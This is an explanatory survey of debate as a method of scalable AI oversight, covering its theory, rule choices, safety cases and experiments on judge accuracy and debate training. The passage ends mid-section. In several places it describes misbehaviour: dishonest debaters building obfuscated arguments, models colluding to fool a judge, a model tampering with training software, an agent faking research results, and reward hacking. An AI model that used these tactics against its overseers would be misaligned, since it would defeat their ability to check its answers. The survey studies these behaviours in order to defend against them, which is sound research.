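The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An argument for a wrong conclusion has at least one wrong step. The critic has to find only one, whereas the proposer has to defend whichever step the critic picks, and each defence gives the critic something new to attack. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim holds, two debaters playing as well as possible will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

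They treat this as a hypothesis to test for each kind of task and judge. It could fail if judges hold on to what they already believed. Training could also cycle if debaters that have become honest forget how to expose lies, so that lying starts to win again.

A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas in a debating contest a team loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. This rule keeps debates short, but it works badly for some conclusions, such as those supported by twenty weak pieces of evidence, which should not fail because one piece is weak. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high.

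### How much a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, to estimate how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

On its own, H can answer only questions it can solve in that time. If a model supplies a solution for it to check, H can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. With two debaters, the first wins a question q if

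$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = 1$$

In words, the first debater can make an opening statement for which it has an answer to any reply, and so on until H accepts. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if the work takes exponential time.

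Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose the proposer states how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. It also states how many are in the lower half of the range, which determines the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic names that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After 100 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction.

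The theorem assumes optimal play, which in this example requires debaters that know the exact count for any range. It therefore allows them unlimited computing power, and it does not show that training would find optimal play. The halving method also fails for simulations with random steps, because a dishonest debater could choose outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

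More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any question debate can efficiently decide, the judge need only read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. In a circuit of 2²⁰ logic gates, about a million, identifying the wrong gate takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits plus the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. The proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A person checking one step of an unfamiliar argument would also need far more context than someone checking a logic gate.

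### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. Each debater claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time, for a total of four or six. They could not misreport a pixel, but a debater claiming the wrong digit could choose pixels that made it look right.

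The judge was a small network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The researchers used a search program to choose each move instead of training debaters. It tried 10,000 continuations per move, which approximates optimal play. One side always had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins, liar free to change digit | Honest side's wins, liar committed to one digit |
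|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column, which contains the paper's headline figures, is not directly comparable with the first. The judge chose among ten digits when it worked from random pixels, but between only two when the liar had committed to a digit. That made its task easier, but the researchers also counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar could change its digit, the judge again considered all ten, and the honest side still won more often than the judge was right by itself.

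In most of the successful lies, the dishonest debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. This small restriction made some lies much easier than others, because an honest debater had no way to show that the extra strokes of an 8 were missing.

The experiment shows that honesty can be the stronger strategy when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. It does not cover a judge that has the same information as the debaters but reasons less well than they do. Later experiments tested whether debate improves verdicts in that case and whether trained language models learn to argue honestly.

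### Choices in the rules

Debaters in the original game choose their own answers and may agree, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. Assigning sides, as in the digit experiment, means that one debater must lie, which gives the other a lie to refute. Kenton and colleagues have the critic argue against every solution, right or wrong. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case for a client regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie because they keep only the proposer's solution.

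In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic decides whether it agrees with the solution before the speeches begin, and both debaters can win or both can lose. This removes the pressure to attack correct work. But if developers trained with this rule, the debaters' rewards would no longer be strictly opposed, and both could be rewarded for agreeing on a wrong answer that the judge would accept.

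The debaters can each propose an answer, or one can propose and the other criticise. With two proposals, the judge only has to pick the better one, but when both are wrong, one of them still wins. With a single proposal, the judge has to decide whether it is correct. This may be harder, but the judge can reject a wrong answer without having a right one.

The order of speaking also matters. In the digit experiment with six pixels and a liar that could change its claimed digit, the honest side won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Kenton and colleagues see a similar advantage for their critic, which can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to write one that will survive any attack. The last speaker can also make a claim that nobody gets to answer.

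If both sides write each statement without seeing the other's, neither gets the last word, but Irving and colleagues warn that this may make the game noisier or harder to learn. They also suggest holding each debate twice with the order swapped, which doubles the judge's reading, or giving one side a handicap, like the extra points the second player gets in Go.

Rewarding only the win or loss also encourages gambling. A debater with a 10% chance of winning honestly and a 20% chance of winning with a bluff gets more expected reward by bluffing, even if the bluff usually fails badly. A graded score would penalize bad losses more than narrow ones, but the judge would have to rate how decisively the winner had won.

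### Arguments too large to search

*Debate update* describes tests of debate that Barnes and Christiano ran in 2020 with people as both debaters and judges. They found that on physics problems, a dishonest debater could make what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion with a fatal error that nobody could find. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

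They give a simple example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests prove that it has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but might have to factor the number to say which. However often the debaters split the range, the judge ends up checking a small part of it that almost certainly contains no factor.

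An honest debater might escape this particular trap by explaining to the judge why factors are hard to find. The physics arguments contained no such clue. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant and would be true about half the time even if the main answer were wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the argument contains several false assumptions, and the dishonest debater does not know which assumptions are false.

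Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge can't simply distrust long ones. A dishonest critic can claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge sees much the same exchange as when an honest critic says this about a flawed argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge that checks one random step will miss the error 99.9% of the time.

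This problem makes it harder to rely on the PSPACE theorem, which assumes that debaters can find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can be trusted roughly to the extent that this debater could check the whole argument itself. They think many important decisions have no argument short enough, or robust enough to a few errors, to pass this test.

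### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, responded with a version of debate in which honesty takes only a reasonable amount of work. The proposer writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The critic can check every step directly, so it can find any flaw. It names the first step it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step.

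For an argument of T steps, the honest side can provably win with work proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The proof uses cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing the rest of the debate, so a debater cannot change its story to suit the latest objection.

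People often disagree about a step, so a second theorem treats each judgement as a probability. In one of the paper's examples, the proposer is a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it must exclude badly designed studies. It estimates that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If the critic disputes this estimate, human raters assess the study. The proposer wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

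This version requires that small changes in the individual judgements have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows as K². With K = 1, the published protocol needs 192 × 150² × ln 100 of them, or about 20 million, to settle a single disputed step. By the theorem, this number does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is still too large to be practical.

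Both theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that a full argument exists that people could have checked. An expert's conclusion may rest on experience that nobody can spell out in steps. If people consistently misjudge a step, the method will reproduce their mistake.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Writing everything out loses the main advantage of the prime-counting example, in which the debaters examined only one path through an enormous argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that advantage while removing the incentive to obfuscate.

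The proposer, or prover, breaks its answer into q subclaims. The critic, or estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, so it does not have to find the false one. The proposer then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces the critic's estimates, and the proposer earns a reward proportional to the critic's error, but only if it predicted the direction of that error. Earlier rounds work the same way, except that they test whether the critic's new probabilities are consistent with its previous ones.

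Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer will probably pick a true one, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer splits that subclaim into ten equally obscure parts, the critic can give each a 99% chance, and the error shrinks to 0.01. The proposer gains almost nothing. If nobody can find the flaw, the proposer loses in this version of debate, whereas the critic lost in earlier versions.

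The proof gives two guarantees about the proposer's expected reward R over a debate with d levels of subclaims:

$$\text{honest proposer: } R \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{any proposer: } R \le \frac{P(\text{correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

The first holds on nearly all questions, whatever the critic does, while the second holds on average across questions if the critic replies well. P(correct) is the share of questions that the proposer answers correctly, and η is a margin that the critic can reduce by using more computing power. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest proposer can secure a reward of 0.0039, while the critic can limit a proposer that is right 60% of the time to 0.0023 plus η.

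The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because a 1% risk of error in each step can add up to a 10% risk for the whole proof.

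Honest proposers have this guarantee only if they can find a stable way to divide the question and can answer every subclaim themselves. Without stability, the method may reject a true answer, but the limit on dishonest proposers still holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using this kind of debate where the evidence is less exact. In July 2026, they corrected an error in their original definition of stability.

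The proof does not provide a usable method. Its bound on the critic's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and for ten subclaims that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good enough critic exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it. It is an open question whether ordinary training would produce such a critic.

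### Collusion and the conditions for safety

Opposed rewards are the main protection against collusion. If two debaters agreed to ignore a flaw, the critic could break the agreement, expose the flaw and win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides when both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the pair could then tell the judge matching lies. They also worried that a very capable model might tamper with the training software so that both sides won every time.

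The rewards help only if the critic learns during training that breaking the agreement earns a higher reward. If it never tries the winning objection, that objection cannot be reinforced. Kenton and colleagues accept that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could easily collude to fool a judge, so they propose starting debate training before models become misaligned.

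*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The argument depends on four claims: that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that the agent's error rate stays low once it is in use, and that the remaining errors cannot cause a disaster.

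| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the models have explored the best strategies | They avoid winning arguments so that training never reinforces them |
| A form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments | False answers win because nobody can find the flaw |
| Sound human judgement, accurately imitated by the judge model | Training rewards shared human errors, or the judge helps the debaters deceive |
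| Stability | Small errors in the subclaims change the conclusion |
| Continued debate training while the agent is in use | The agent behaves differently once training ends |
| A setting where one error does little damage | A single bad action is enough to cause a disaster |

The last condition is why the agent works in an isolated data centre, which its developers reset after each task so that it cannot build up a long series of small sabotages. If an agent took 100 actions with a 1% error rate, we would expect one bad action. Serious sabotage that required ten bad actions would therefore be unlikely, unless the agent could save its errors for a single task.

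Even prover–estimator debate does not fully protect against false answers, as the second condition requires. A proposer could use one word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the whole argument is invalid. A judge that sees only the final subclaim would not notice. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies, but nobody has yet combined it with the probability-based method.

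Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques do not support a strong argument of this kind. They do not know how to show that a model has explored its best strategies, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest conditions to meet.

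## Whether debate makes a judge's verdicts more accurate

The theorems behind debate assume that the debaters play optimally, which no existing language model does. Researchers have therefore measured whether a judge recognises correct answers more often after reading a debate than after reading one side's argument or no argument at all. They usually prompt the debaters instead of training them. The results matter for training because a model would be rewarded for a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

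### Consultancy as a baseline

The usual comparison is with consultancy, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces to Michael and colleagues (2023). One model, the consultant, argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. Researchers typically run each question twice, assigning the consultant the right answer once and a wrong answer once. If the judge believes the consultant with probability p_r when the assigned answer is right and p_w when it is wrong, the judge's accuracy is

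$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - p_w)$$

If a consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, a judge that believes the consultant 90% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong, is right only 50% of the time. In a debate, the same judge hears a case for each answer and has to choose between them, so its tendency to agree lowers its accuracy less.

Making the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time can overstate debate's advantage, because a policy that usually solves its tasks would argue for wrong answers less often. In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. If that answer is right 74% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 74% accurate, but its verdicts are useless as rewards because every response earns the same one. A fair test therefore has to report how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones,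 as well as its overall accuracy.

### When the judge cannot see the text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long texts that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate for one or two turns, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters. Slides from *alignment workshop 2023* (2023) report that human judges were 84% accurate with debate, significantly better than with consultancy, even though the debates were 68% as long. Many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

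Debates between GPT-4 models did not help judges in that study, but Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with GPT-4-Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters argued over science-fiction stories for three rounds and could quote the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive.

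| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The second result may be partly because the judge agreed with the consultant unusually often, about 90% of the time according to a speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The speaker's own team used a better-calibrated judge and still found that only debate gave a significant improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports this result with trained debaters.

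The judge could not read the story, so debate may have produced these gains by showing the judge more of the relevant evidence, without making it any better at assessing an argument. Two opponents quoting the story reveal more of that evidence than one consultant does. A model judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5% accuracy, well above its accuracy after a debate.

### When the judge can see everything

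Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before judges that were as strong or weaker. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

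Debate beat assigned consultancy on every set. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but it did not beat letting the judge read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. The researchers concluded that consultancy was probably a weak baseline, and suggested that the judges' training had prepared them better for answering questions than for assessing debates.

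They also let the models choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge was as easily convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the first model was right, but much better at spotting when it was wrong. This tradeoff is useful for training because the policy would otherwise earn rewards for its mistakes.

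### Gains in three pairings out of five

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The proposer wrote its own solution, and the critic could agree or disagree with it. The baseline was open consultancy, so nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong.

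The team scored the judges by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 0.43, because it never identifies an incorrect one. The table gives gains in hundredths of macro-F1. Its last two columns give shares of all verdicts, first under consultancy and then under debate.

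| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain | All errors | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 19.5% → 12.1% | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 19.2% → 8.3% | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 30.3% → 19.3% | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 18.1% → 16.9% | 13.5% → 13.5% |
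| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.6% → 22.4% | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings. It made no measurable difference in the other two, though a gain of up to about three to five points could have gone undetected there. The overall error rate also fell in the first three pairings, which matters because a judge can score higher on macro-F1 just by giving more balanced verdicts.

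Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. False positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, and the drop looks larger as a share of wrong solutions alone. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 22 of the 45 wrong solutions after consultancy and 10 after debate. The judge did not reject noticeably more correct solutions in any of the three pairings.

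### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They measured the first condition in macro-F1, but plain accuracy gives the same pattern. For the second, Claude Opus reviewed a set of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done its own checking.

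| Judge | Judge's accuracy from the solution alone | Critic's accuracy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 67% | 53% |

In one debate, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The lowest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a three-node case that neither debater had tested, saw that the program produced the wrong total, and rejected the program.

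In the other case, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic identified this input but misreported the output. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly stated in a table that the program handled 0 separately, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The two conditions are plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish them. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either is enough alone. The two pairings that failed were both on code, and the three that succeeded were also the most capable. A language model labelled the judges' behaviour, and no human checked its labels. Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a well-supported hypothesis and suggest that developers measure both conditions on their own tasks before using debate.

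In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, so the judge gained little beyond the critic's own opinion. That opinion was informative because the critic could either agree or object. In many forms of debate, the critic must always object, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to evaluate the content of the objection. This is a harder test of whether the judge can check arguments.

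### Stronger judges, simpler prompts and fewer speeches

The size of the gain also depended on how well the judge did without a critic. The judge's original prompt told it to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own test. Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, then had the Qwen3.5-122B debates judged again, both by the original judge and by one as large as the debaters.

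| Judge and prompt | Consultancy macro-F1 | Debate macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 |

With the simpler prompt, debate scores hardly changed, while consultancy scores rose until the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A prompt that handicaps consultancy, the baseline, can account for about half of debate's apparent advantage. The simpler prompt didn't help every model, though, and it lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all formats. A developer who can use a judge as strong as the policy has less to gain from a critic, at least on these programming problems.

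Rebuttals had no measurable value. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. With the Gemini models, leaving out the rebuttals cut the estimated cost of a debate from $0.49 to $0.13 per puzzle. A second consultant was no substitute for a critic, since it made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing on code and lowered the smaller pairing's score. These results concern single verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

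Comparisons like these need reliable labels. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that after debate, judges accepted far more programs that were labeled wrong. The researchers attributed this to flaws in the benchmark, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which is impossible, so it rejected every working program. A judge that correctly accepted such a program would have been marked wrong.

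### Human judges and weaker models

The evidence on human judges is more recent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false claim about an unfamiliar technology, then choose again after reading an exchange in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued. The researchers arranged for about half the people in each group to start with a false belief about the technology.

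Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. These percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and the debate group started well below chance, so the final scores are weak evidence that debate is better than consultancy. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when researchers combined people's votes and weighted them by confidence.

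The results for model judges were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of the other six models changed significantly, although Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found a clearer negative result with difficult academic questions. They kept 620 questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right, then asked GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B to judge. On average, the judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time after a debate, about the same as guessing, and 57.0% of the time after reading independent arguments from the same two models.

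Letting the models change their answers and look for the source of their disagreement raised accuracy to 62.1%. But the models almost always ended up agreeing, and the judge almost always accepted their answer, so the judge contributed little. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have been more accurate, at 64.6%. The method also assumes that the models cooperate in good faith, and they might stop doing so if they were trained for a reward.

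These judges were much weaker than the debaters, yet debate did not help. A large gap gives the critic more to tell the judge but makes the judge less able to check the critic's arguments. Jiang and colleagues found that stronger judges did better with debate than with the cooperative method. This fits Elasky and colleagues' explanation that debate works best when the judge cannot easily find a flaw but can confirm it once someone points it out.

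### Picking the best of many arguments

The experiments with single judges showed that more accurate verdicts do not guarantee a better policy. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, therefore measured the proposer's accuracy, approximating training with best-of-n selection, which takes less compute.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that a solution was correct after reading each exchange. The team could then calculate what would happen if each debater picked its best option from a smaller sample. If there are N options and option a has rank k, with rank N the best, the chance that it wins among n random draws is

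$$P(a) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being chosen at n = 1 and an 18% chance at n = 10. Increasing n therefore imitates a policy that is learning to favour what the judge rewards. The same formula applies to the critic's choices with the ranking reversed, because the critic's objective is a low score from the judge.

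Suppose the judge alone scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so the proposer favours the wrong one. Three possible critiques would lower the wrong solution's score to 0.8, 0.7 or 0.1, and the right one's to 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5.

| | Wrong solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Random critique | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Critic picks the best of three draws | 0.28 | 0.53 |

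A random critique already puts the right solution ahead. Choosing the critique more carefully widens the lead but doesn't change which solution wins.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but become less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference on average, though it helped on some problems, typically when a stronger critic could calculate a counterexample that a weaker one missed.

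The benefit varied by task. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and critiques and rebuttals both helped further. On formal mathematical proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate. Rebuttals may have mattered more here than in Elasky and colleagues' tests because the critic had to attack every solution, so the proposer needed a chance to answer false objections.

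A positive result with best-of-n selection shows that a form of debate can steer a proposer towards better answers among those it already writes. Arcadia Alignment treats this as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. Selection happens separately on each question, so it cannot show whether a policy would learn a trick that fools the judge on many questions. Training can also change the policy far more than selection does, and might produce critiques that were missing from the original 50, so the lack of benefit from stronger critics doesn't show that training the critic would be useless.

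The main experiment covered only 28 questions, chosen because the proposer usually failed them, although 30 randomly selected questions gave similar results. The debaters could not reason privately before speaking, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them. Generating the arguments cost about $500 per question, which is little compared with a full training run but too much to test many questions or longer debates.

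## What happens when models are trained by debate

A model that has not been trained to debate argues only as well as its earlier training allows. Training it to win debates could teach it to make better arguments or to trick the judge more effectively, and finding out which requires a training experiment.

Arnesen and colleagues ran one in 2024. The only earlier attempt they knew of, by Radhakrishnan (2023), had not made judges significantly more accurate.

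### Learning to argue over a hidden story

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They argued over reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, and the judge could read only the parts of each text that they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then replied once.

The reward was the judge's confidence in a debater's answer, so the judge had to give sensible probabilities. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though half the consultants were defending wrong answers. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on human verdicts.

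The debaters first imitated transcripts of earlier debates, then practised against themselves. At each of a debater's two turns, the program sampled two speeches and continued the debate from each. A speech's reward r was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the continuations. Each debate produced three pairs of speeches to compare, one from the first turn and two from the second. The 1,252 questions, each argued from both sides, produced 7,512 pairs per round of training.

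Ordinary DPO would record only which speech in a pair did better. This version also used the size of the difference, by training towards a target probability of

$$P(\text{speech 1 preferred}) = \sigma\big(7\,(r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

If the two speeches left the judge 80% and 60% confident, the target is 80%. If they left it 61% and 60% confident, the target is 52%, so a trivial difference has almost no effect.

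During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, winning about 50% of verdicts, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

The speeches suggest why. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they learned probably worked only on the judge used to train them.

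Most of the benefit of debate came from the judge reading a case for both answers, and the debaters' replies to each other added little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's speeches. Scoring those consultants separately and averaging the results gave 72%, and a single consultant gave 68%. One-speech debates, which gave the debaters no chance to reply, worked as well as two-speech debates.

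Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

### One model in two roles

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported an experiment that did measure this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The setup imitates a company using its previous model to supervise the training of its next one.

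The proposer reasons privately and then writes a solution. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes on whether the final answer is correct, repeating this eight times independently. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes that the answer is correct, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes are that the answer is correct, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

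Averaging eight votes from the judge makes the reward less noisy. If the judge has a 75% chance of accepting a solution, the standard deviation is 0.43 for a single vote and 0.15 for the average of eight.

The same network plays both proposer and critic, under different prompts. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random, generates any earlier turns once, and samples several responses at the chosen turn. It therefore compares solutions with other solutions to the same problem, and critiques with other critiques of the same solution. About half of each batch trains the proposer and half the critic.

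The critic also had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to its private reasoning or to the proposer's solution.

To detect reward hacking, the team tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = (a - w)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

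Here a is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, w is the share of wrong ones that it accepts, p is the share of all solutions that are right, and q is the share of all solutions that it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness scores 0. Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right, both early and late in training:

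| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The policy's reward has risen by 0.27, but its mathematics has not improved. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in this coefficient as the sign of reward hacking.

### The height of the peak and what came after

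Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with RLVR. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} = 0.45$$

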